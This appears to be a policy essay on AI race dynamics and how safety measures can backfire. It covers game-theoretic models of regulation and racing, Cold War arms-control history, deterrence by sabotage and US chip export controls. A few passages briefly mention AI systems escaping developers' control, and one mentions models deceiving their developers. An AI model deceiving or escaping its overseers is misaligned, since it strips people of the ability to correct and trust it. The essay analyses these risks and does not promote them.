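|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.4 for the generalist | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.353 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 for the generalist and 1.0 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

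The same minimum of 0.4 makes the product safer if it applies to the generalist, because the specialist still adds its usual 0.25. Strong rules for both companies double safety and raise each company's earnings by about 17 percent. Without a rule, each company pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but gets only half of the revenue, so both add too little. They could promise each other to add more, but the specialist moves last and would break its promise unless a rule bound them both.

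The companies might avoid the bad outcome by agreeing on a different split of the revenue once they know the rule. Laufer and colleagues simulated three ways of bargaining, which maximize the companies' total profit, the product of their profits, or the smaller of the two. Some weak rules still reduced safety under each. They also prove that, with costs of this general form, at least one weak rule on specialists reduces safety if the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without it.

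The proofs cover one generalist and one specialist with no rivals, so this backfire does not involve leakage to a competitor. Competition could weaken the result, because a real generalist sells its model to thousands of businesses and directly to the public, and it would lose many of these customers if it left out safety to exploit a rule in one field. The proofs also assume that a specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out. That may be true of a medical chatbot's accuracy, but a hospital can't do much about a base model that can explain how to make biological weapons. A rule against dangers of that kind has to apply to the generalist anyway.

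### When a race needs a rule

Laufer and colleagues warn about rules that are too weak. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, also find that a rule can be too strict. They use evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy whichever strategies have earned others the most. (Han later helped to run the racing experiment with pairs of players.)

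In the model, careful developers pay for precautions and advance at a speed of 1, while careless ones advance at a faster speed, s. A careless developer has a chance p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the end of the race is near, the final prize matters far more than anything a developer earns along the way.

Two careful developers finish together and share the prize. Two careless ones also share it, but they get it s times as fast, so they do better on average unless the chance of disaster is high enough. Careful development is better for the group if

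p > 1 − 1/s

But careful strategies spread by imitation only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The second threshold is higher because a careless developer beats a careful one to the whole prize. Against an equal mix of opponents, speed and disasters aside, it wins three times as much as a careful developer does. If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent:

| Chance of disaster | Better for the developers as a group | What developers come to do | Effect of requiring precautions |
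|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Careless | Careless | Harmful to the developers |
| 33% to 78% | Careful | Careless | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Careful | Careful | Mostly unnecessary |

In a simulation with a 75 percent chance of disaster, 81 percent of developers ended up careless, although all would have done better by being careful. With more than two competitors, the range in which a rule helps widens.

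In a long race, developers often stay careful without a regulator. Many start carefully and then copy their opponent's last move, a strategy that works even when outsiders seldom detect carelessness. This strategy fails in a short race, because a developer that takes precautions in even one round loses to one that never does. By the same logic, if a rule binds only one of two developers in a short race, that developer loses to its careless rival.

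The lower threshold is a misleading guide for governments. Han and colleagues count only developers' gains and losses, and in their model a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. On that basis, a 30 percent chance of disaster can be worth accepting for speed. A government that also counted the harm to the public would want precautions at a much lower risk, so the range in which a rule does harm would shrink and might disappear.

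In a follow-up paper on voluntary safety commitments, Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira (2022) suggest a way to avoid rules that are too strict. Developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to be careful, and only those who sign and break it face a penalty. In the model, this produces good results for the developers in short races at every level of risk. But real companies can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025 with the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

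## When one state's precaution looks like a threat to another

A government can make the companies on its territory follow a safety rule, but no authority can make the United States or China follow one. Each has to judge for itself what the other is preparing. When one of them takes a step purely for its own protection, the other may feel threatened and arm itself, leaving both less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

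The political scientist John Herz named this problem the "security dilemma" in 1950. He argued that groups with no authority above them must fear attack, so they gather power, which frightens their neighbours into preparing for the worst, even if nobody wants a war. Charles Glaser writes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that the dilemma explains why states can compete and fight even when their basic goals don't conflict.

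### Why intentions are hard to read

Governments could escape the dilemma if they could prove they were harmless, but most weapons can both defend and attack. A tank division that guards a border can also cross it. A peaceful government may have a different leader in five years, while its weapons last for decades. Leaders who know they mean no harm tend to assume their rival knows it too, so they take the rival's alarm as a sign of hostility.

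Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that two things determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, which includes whether it pays to strike first. The other is whether defensive measures look different from offensive ones. Together they give four situations:

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
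|---|---|---|
| Defence looks like offence | Most dangerous: states need weapons that threaten others and can't show that they mean no harm | States alarm each other, but each can protect itself without endangering the rest very much |
| Defence looks different | A peaceful state can show its intentions through the weapons it chooses, but protecting itself is expensive | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

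When two rival states have nuclear weapons, neither can reliably stop the other's missiles, so each stays safe by being able to retaliate. Submarines that hide at sea protect this ability and therefore count as defensive, even though they carry weapons that can destroy cities. A shield that protects cities, however, can look like preparation for an attack because it threatens the rival's ability to retaliate.

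### Spirals and deterrence

In a 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two views of how a rival responds to firmness. In the spiral view, the rival is mainly afraid. Threats and new weapons make it more afraid and more dangerous, while restraint can calm it. In the deterrence view, the rival is ambitious and looks for weakness, so firmness stops it and concessions invite further demands.

People who hold the spiral view often point to the years before 1914, when Europe's powers frightened each other with new armies and fleets. Those who hold the deterrence view point to 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia and he went on to take more. These examples are open to dispute. The historian Fritz Fischer, for example, argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders wanted to expand in 1914 and accepted the risk of a general war to do so.

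The right policy depends on whether the rival wants safety or gain, and governments usually can't tell. If a government mistakes a frightened rival for an ambitious one, its precautions can backfire, and if it makes the opposite mistake, the rival can exploit its restraint. The Cold War includes examples of both defensive measures and restraint, though historians still argue about what caused rivals to respond as they did.

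### Missile defence and McNamara's speech

In the 1960s, the Soviet Union began to build a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said in a speech in San Francisco on September 18, 1967 that any nuclear build-up by one side, offensive or defensive, would cause the other to react. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". If the Soviet system threatened America's ability to retaliate, the United States would add enough weapons to get through it.

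Soviet leaders found this hard to accept. By McNamara's later account, Premier Alexei Kosygin had that summer angrily insisted that defence was moral and offence immoral. McNamara's speech also announced a limited American missile defence, which he justified by the danger of a Chinese attack.

The United States responded to the Soviet system by putting several warheads on each missile, partly to overwhelm such defences. In 1972, the two countries signed a treaty that limited each to two missile defence sites, and they later reduced the limit to one.

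The Moscow system was only one cause of the American build-up, so this history only partly fits the pattern of a spiral that an agreement then slowed. Ted Greenwood found in his 1975 history of multiple warheads that the technology also appealed to engineers and to an air force that wanted to hit more targets. Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, argued in 1974 that the United States had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build, so it could hardly have been overreacting to them. Both countries also kept adding warheads after the treaty had removed the threat of nationwide defences.

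The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon writes that this withdrawal and American missile defence appear to have contributed to new Russian weapons. One is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances underwater, where missile defences can't stop it. American defences were far too small to stop a full Russian attack, but Russia had to consider that they might become more capable.

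### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. The Americans and British went ahead with theirs, and the Soviets resumed testing in the autumn. By early November, all three countries had stopped, as talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva.

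The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had no treaty and no inspectors, yet their pause in nuclear testing lasted almost three years. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume unless the Western powers did. The Soviet Union resumed anyway on September 1, 1961, and the United States began testing underground two weeks later. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever.

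Critics of the moratorium saw the Soviet tests as proof that a rival would exploit informal restraint, because such a large series must have taken months to prepare. President Kennedy said in 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. Other explanations put less weight on American restraint. Khrushchev was confronting the West over Berlin, his generals knew they had fewer long-range missiles than the Americans, and France, an American ally, had begun testing in 1960.

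The pause in nuclear testing still spared the world three years of fallout, and the talks held during it helped prepare the 1963 treaty that banned atmospheric tests. Two months before the signing, Kennedy announced that the United States would not resume such tests unless others did. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from far away, but in 1961 the Americans failed to see the Soviet preparations to resume testing. A pause in AI training has a similar weakness, because a state can quietly prepare to restart.

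### Biological weapons after 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon gave up biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a country with nuclear weapons, and that poorer countries might copy an American programme. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but it had no inspection system.

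The Soviet Union then expanded its own programme in secret. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. The whole effort employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

This case seems to support the deterrence view, but fear may also have played a part. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were lying about giving up their weapons. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that American intelligence had strengthened this belief by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas also stress that Soviet biologists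 persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons.

Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons programme probably did not cause the Soviet one, which had begun decades earlier, so there is little reason to say it backfired. The United States also gave up little, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. But the decision failed to reassure the Soviet Union, partly because the same equipment can make vaccines and biological weapons. Soviet officials who suspected American laboratories of lying had no way to check.

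### The matched nuclear cuts of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. He also promised to remove short-range nuclear weapons from ships and to take bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev matched most of these steps and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

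The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections, although American officials later said that Russia had not completed its promised cuts. The speed and detail of Gorbachev's reply suggest that Bush's announcement influenced him, but both leaders also had other good reasons to act. A coup had failed in Moscow five weeks before the announcement, and neither leader wanted nuclear shells scattered across a country that was breaking apart. The Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had also dissolved, so many short-range weapons no longer had a purpose.

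In all these cases, the response depended heavily on what the other side already wanted and what it could see. When Bush offered restraint, the Soviet government needed to cut its arsenal anyway. When Nixon did, Soviet officials distrusted him and Soviet scientists wanted to expand their weapons program. An American president who announced a pause in AI could expect a reply like Gorbachev's only if China's leaders already had their own reasons to pause.

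### What a safe AI project looks like from outside

American officials and executives often say that their country must reach advanced AI first, so that it can develop the technology safely and protect democracy. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes an essay from the same year in which Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". An official in Beijing who read such statements would have reason to treat an American safety project as a bid for dominance.

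Defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart from offensive ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost the same and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors who learned enough to check whether a state was keeping its promise would also learn military and commercial secrets.

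Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They expect a project to build it to need enormous data centres that satellites can see and inspectors can distinguish from civilian AI. But the companies closest to this goal are commercial and use the same chips to train new models and to serve customers, so satellites can show that a data centre exists but not what it is being used for.

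In his essay, Fearon considers it very unlikely that a state could use advanced AI to find all of a nuclear rival's hidden submarines and mobile missiles and disarm it, as some strategists fear. Thousands of pieces of hardware would have to work the first time, without a rehearsal, and the defender could add decoys or hide weapons elsewhere. He also expects AI to favour defenders in most ordinary wars, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire.

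If he is right, AI belongs in Jervis's less dangerous column. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. He advises the leading country not to oversell the military power of AGI. American companies have a strong incentive to oversell it, since bold predictions attract investors.

Hardened data centres show how difficult it is to classify a measure as defensive. Anthropic cited protecting its model weights as one reason for its delay in November, and better security also helps keep models away from criminals. Mueller argues that most such protection gives a state little power to attack anyone, so it should frighten rivals less than ordinary weapons do.

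Katzke and Futerman argue that if spies can steal a project's results, rivals keep up and the project gains no lead. Security good enough to stop the spies, they argue, deprives rivals of a peaceful way to keep up and gives them more reason to attack before the project succeeds. Mueller's point holds for a rival that has no plans to break in, but to one that relies on theft or sabotage to stay safe, the same security looks like a threat, much as missile defence does.

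### The argument for a lead

The best-known case for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it complete military dominance, and that the free world could not let China get there first. He also argued for a lead on safety grounds, saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A country a year ahead could spend several months making its systems safe and still finish first, while a country one week ahead could not.

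Two other arguments support speed. Powerful models give safety researchers more to study, as Amodei argues, and can also help with the research. Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that the most dangerous period may be the uncertain one before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners to keep up.

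A weak point in the argument for gaining a lead in AI is that whoever holds the lead must choose to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration, which speaks of "global AI dominance", would slow down for safety once it was ahead. They also note that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China accepts American terms, or loses its power without intolerable harm, and does not start a war first. An American monopoly could also give whoever controlled it enough power to end democracy at home.

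A lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that no single advance may be decisive. Dominance might require a very large gap, and rivals could narrow it by stealing models or copying the models' answers. They point out that AI companies' security was well below the level needed to stop the best-equipped state spies. If a rapid burst of AI progress did create a large gap, it would also raise the chance that the leader lost control of its systems, and in that case no country would be dominant.

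### How racing can make a rival race

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a state might race despite a serious risk to everyone. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it. They also think that if they don't build it, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If they regard these outcomes as equally bad, they will build it.

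This reasoning treats China's 20 percent as fixed. If American restraint lowered it to 5 percent, the same leaders would do better to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one country's choice does influence its rival's in this way. When one country races, its rival sees a greater danger of falling permanently behind and may also conclude that no agreement is possible. Predicting that China will race can therefore help bring that about. They leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no real government is that predictable.

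Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find no clear public sign that China is racing to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher who concludes that people linked to the United States created and spread almost all of the story that China is racing. They add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are still absent.

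Public evidence can't rule out a hidden programme, and Biopreparat shows how long one can last behind a civilian front. A frontier AI project would be harder to hide, since it needs far more electricity and advanced chips than a germ laboratory does. The evidence suggests that China probably hasn't begun an all-out national race, but it gives little indication of what China's leaders would do if the United States began one.

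### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that if one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

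Rivals would begin with spying and secret sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would gain nothing by racing, so the threat alone might lead it to agree to go slower.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that such a system might allow more time for safety work but doubt that it would last. Better algorithms and chips will gradually let developers build dangerous AI without huge data centres, and saboteurs can't destroy the ideas behind it. Cyberattacks have seldom caused severe, precisely targeted damage, even in wars between countries that are good at them. If AI projects became too secure for hackers, states could attack them only with missiles, and firing missiles at a nuclear power could start a nuclear war.

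The plan also requires both sides to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Nuclear deterrence aims to prevent a clear event, whereas AI improves month by month. A government might mistake a commercial data centre for a secret project, or miss a real one. Mueller adds that a saboteur who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation.

Deterrence by sabotage therefore conflicts with some of the most basic safety measures. It works only while rivals can damage each other's projects, so a country has an incentive to leave its data centres exposed. Mueller mentions that deliberate vulnerability could reassure a rival but notes that it would be difficult to arrange, since America's AI facilities are widely dispersed and belong to many private companies. Those companies also have good reason to secure their facilities against all intruders.

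Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would attack a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, especially while many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. METR's published estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is an early sign of this kind, and both Chinese and American officials can read it.

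### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think a race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Jervis also used the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to leave.

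In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show that one model can produce either game. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. Whatever they choose, one of them will build it. The first to do so gets a payoff of A and the other gets B, but if either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is below one half.

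Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 percent. If the added danger costs each country 1 point, the expected payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma (the American payoff comes first):

| Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1) | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| US accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If it costs 4 points and nothing else changes, they form a stag hunt:

| Stag hunt (c = 4) | China holds back | China accelerates |
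|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| US accelerates | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance can't help in a single round. Even if the United States were certain that China would hold back, it would get 7 by accelerating and only 6 by holding back. Repeated play can change this, as it does for companies that make conditional promises. In the stag hunt, with the same certainty, the United States would get 6 by holding back and only 4 by accelerating, so each country would accelerate only out of fear that the other will.

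The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if c is larger. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before it counts the danger. In the example it is 2 points. The same payoffs also show how much trust a stag hunt needs. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than

(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

The chance has to exceed 50 percent with a cost of 4, but only 20 percent with a cost of 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so no amount of trust is enough.

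Katzke and Futerman also think that superintelligence creates a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They reason that a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for would also be terrible to lose control of or fight a war over. In their illustrative table, both countries get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With those numbers, each country should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do so, and even weak verification could therefore be enough. The result depends on how bad they assume a race to be.

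The dividing line can also be expressed as a chance of catastrophe. Suppose holding back means not building superintelligence at all, and whoever builds it first either wins or causes a catastrophe for everyone. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. If a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, that chance has to exceed 50 percent.

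How bad it would be to lose to the other country doesn't affect whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country whose rival holds back can't lose to it. But it does affect how much a country must trust its rival before it should hold back too. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −90 and has a 20 percent chance of happening. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to do the same. If losing is worth −50 instead, that threshold rises to 71 percent. Aschenbrenner's fear of Chinese dominance is therefore a good reason to demand strong verification, but it does not by itself make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

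Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

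Their numbers barely support this. With these payoffs, racing does just as well as holding back against a rival that holds back, and still does better against one that races, so a country with any doubt about its rival's restraint does better to race. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters and argue that cooperation has benefits of its own. If those benefits raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, the game would be a stag hunt, and a country should hold back if its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

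The RAND model assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. This makes racing look more attractive, because a country whose rival is already accelerating adds no risk by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer could add to the danger. In the stag hunt above, if this added danger lowered each country's payoff by more than 2 points, holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

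*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes growing risks to everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. As in the other models, the outcome depends on how dangerous the countries think AI is.

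All this assumes both governments see the same game. If American leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent and Chinese leaders put it at 1 percent, the Americans may be in a stag hunt while the Chinese are in a prisoner's dilemma. American restraint would then reassure China without giving it a reason to hold back. A government may therefore have to persuade its rival that the danger is real before persuading it of its own good intentions.

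Sharing safety research could help. During the Cold War, as Rendall and colleagues note, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, since neither country wanted the other to lose control of a bomb. A country that shares a method for keeping AI under control also gives its rival evidence that control is difficult. Some safety methods also make AI more useful, so the best things to share may be tests that reveal when a model is deceiving its developers.

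## Chip export controls and China's response

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run advanced AI. China has responded by limiting mineral exports, funding its own chipmakers, and pressing Chinese companies to stop buying from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. Some critics think the controls have backfired by helping to create the rival chip industry they were supposed to hold back.

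### What the controls restrict, and why

The 2022 rules required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips. They also covered the machines and expertise Chinese factories would need to make such chips. Later rules added high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip as fast as the chip can process it.

The Commerce Department justified the first rules on military and human rights grounds, saying China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own people. A few weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Neither mentioned the danger that people might lose control of AI.

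US chip policy has also had other motives. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes how a worldwide licensing plan of January 2025 would have tied other countries to American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. National security alone does not easily explain the deal of December 2025, in which President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a fairly advanced chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

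Some advocates defend the controls as a way to gain time for safety. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that denying chips to authoritarian states gives democracies a buffer, which they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. Like Aschenbrenner's case for a lead, this argument depends on the leader using the time for safety. It also requires the controls to widen the gap between American and Chinese models.

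### Four years of action and response

The main steps on both sides were:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Complains to the World Trade Organization that December |
| 2023 | Restricts the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 limits (October) | Requires licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics (August) |
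| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and blacklists about 140 companies | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day later |
| January–May 2025 | Issues a worldwide licensing plan, then declines to enforce it; halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip (April) | Requires licences to export several rare earth metals (April) |
| July–September 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Summons Nvidia over the H20's security and discourages companies from buying its chips |
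| September–November 2025 | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries, then suspends this for a year | Greatly expands its rare earth controls, then suspends this for a year |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Agrees to consider H200 sales case by case | Customs officials hold up H200 imports |
| November 2026 | Restricts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Response not yet clear |

China's December 2024 ban came so soon after the American rules that it was almost certainly retaliation. Other steps had different causes. The April 2025 rare earth licences, for example, followed Trump's tariffs and so belong to a wider trade dispute.

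The United States has also both tightened and loosened its controls. Its halt to H20 sales lasted only three months, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. When sales resumed, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology but would not sell them its best chips. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that this made them more determined to keep companies from buying the H20.

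Beijing spent heavily on its own chip industry throughout. In May 2024 it set up a third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In 2025, according to Reuters, it told data centres built with state money to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them.

The rule of November 2026 addresses a gap in the earlier ones. A Chinese company could not import Nvidia's best chips, but it could rent them in a data centre in Malaysia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power available to China this way at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of computing power.)

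Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between buildings. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

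The Commerce Department's export office, BIS (2026), justified the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that it came as Trump was preparing for talks with Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Less than three weeks later, the chip analysts SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

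### Chip location checks

Unlike a sales ban, chip location checks are meant to show whether people are obeying a limit. Without them, an official who approves a shipment to Singapore has little way of knowing whether the chips are still there a year later.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a unique secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Delaying the reply could make the chip appear farther away, but it could not appear closer unless someone extracted its key.

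In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips before export, and members of both parties backed a similar bill in the House. In July, Trump's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, about two weeks after the company won back permission to sell the H20. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the chip, citing the American lawmakers' proposals and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

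Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that allowed remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches either and never should, because hackers and hostile governments could use them. That August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. The devices were not in Nvidia's chips, but the report is unlikely to have reassured the regulator.

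The summons seems to have contributed to a collapse in sales. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to late April 2025, before the American halt took effect, and only about $50 million in the quarter to late October, when sales were legal again. But Lutnick's remarks, the regulator's suspicion and Beijing's wish to help Huawei also worked against sales, so the figures can't show how much the proposed location checks mattered.

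Nvidia has since accepted a form of checking. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the company had built optional software that would show which country a chip was in. On November 30, 2026, facing hearings in Congress about smuggling, Nvidia said it would require companies that rent out its chips to use a tool that verifies users' identity and location (Stepansky, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026).

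These checks could one day support an agreement to limit AI, since each side would want to know where the other's chips are. But they would not be enough on their own because, like satellite images, they don't show what the chips are doing. The Chinese regulator's reaction also suggests that if one country designs the checks and uses them to enforce its own embargo, the other will probably treat them as surveillance. Both countries would be more likely to accept a shared system if they could inspect its design, it had no shutdown function, and it covered Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

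### Did the controls cause China's chip drive?

The claim that the controls backfired has three premises: that they caused China's push for self-sufficiency, that the push succeeded, and that the result is more dangerous than what would have happened without them. The investment column *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) argues for the first two. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which was losing billions of dollars in sales under the controls, called them "a failure" in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies on.

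China's push to make its own chips began before the 2022 controls. The government set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed to replace most imported chips. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019. By then the United States had temporarily cut off one Chinese telecoms company and blacklisted Huawei, so American pressure may explain some of the effort between 2018 and 2022, but it can't explain the first fund.

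The controls brought Chinese chipmakers customers they had struggled to win even with subsidies. Large internet companies preferred Nvidia because its chips were faster and its software was better, and many turned to Huawei only when they could no longer count on Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and the research group Epoch AI expects about 1.5 million in 2026. But demand for AI chips rose sharply worldwide, so Huawei's sales would presumably have grown even without the controls.

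The American ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China creates demand for Huawei's, while the ban on selling chipmaking machines and memory makes it harder for Huawei to meet that demand. Banning only the sale of Nvidia's chips would be much more likely to backfire. Huawei's full order book, which some critics point to, shows the effect of the Nvidia ban but not of the other restrictions.

By 2025, China was also rejecting chips that the United States was willing to sell. Hart (2026) writes in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist. If Chinese officials learned from the controls that American supply is unreliable, the controls are still partly responsible for this rejection. But the officials may have wanted to protect domestic firms all along.

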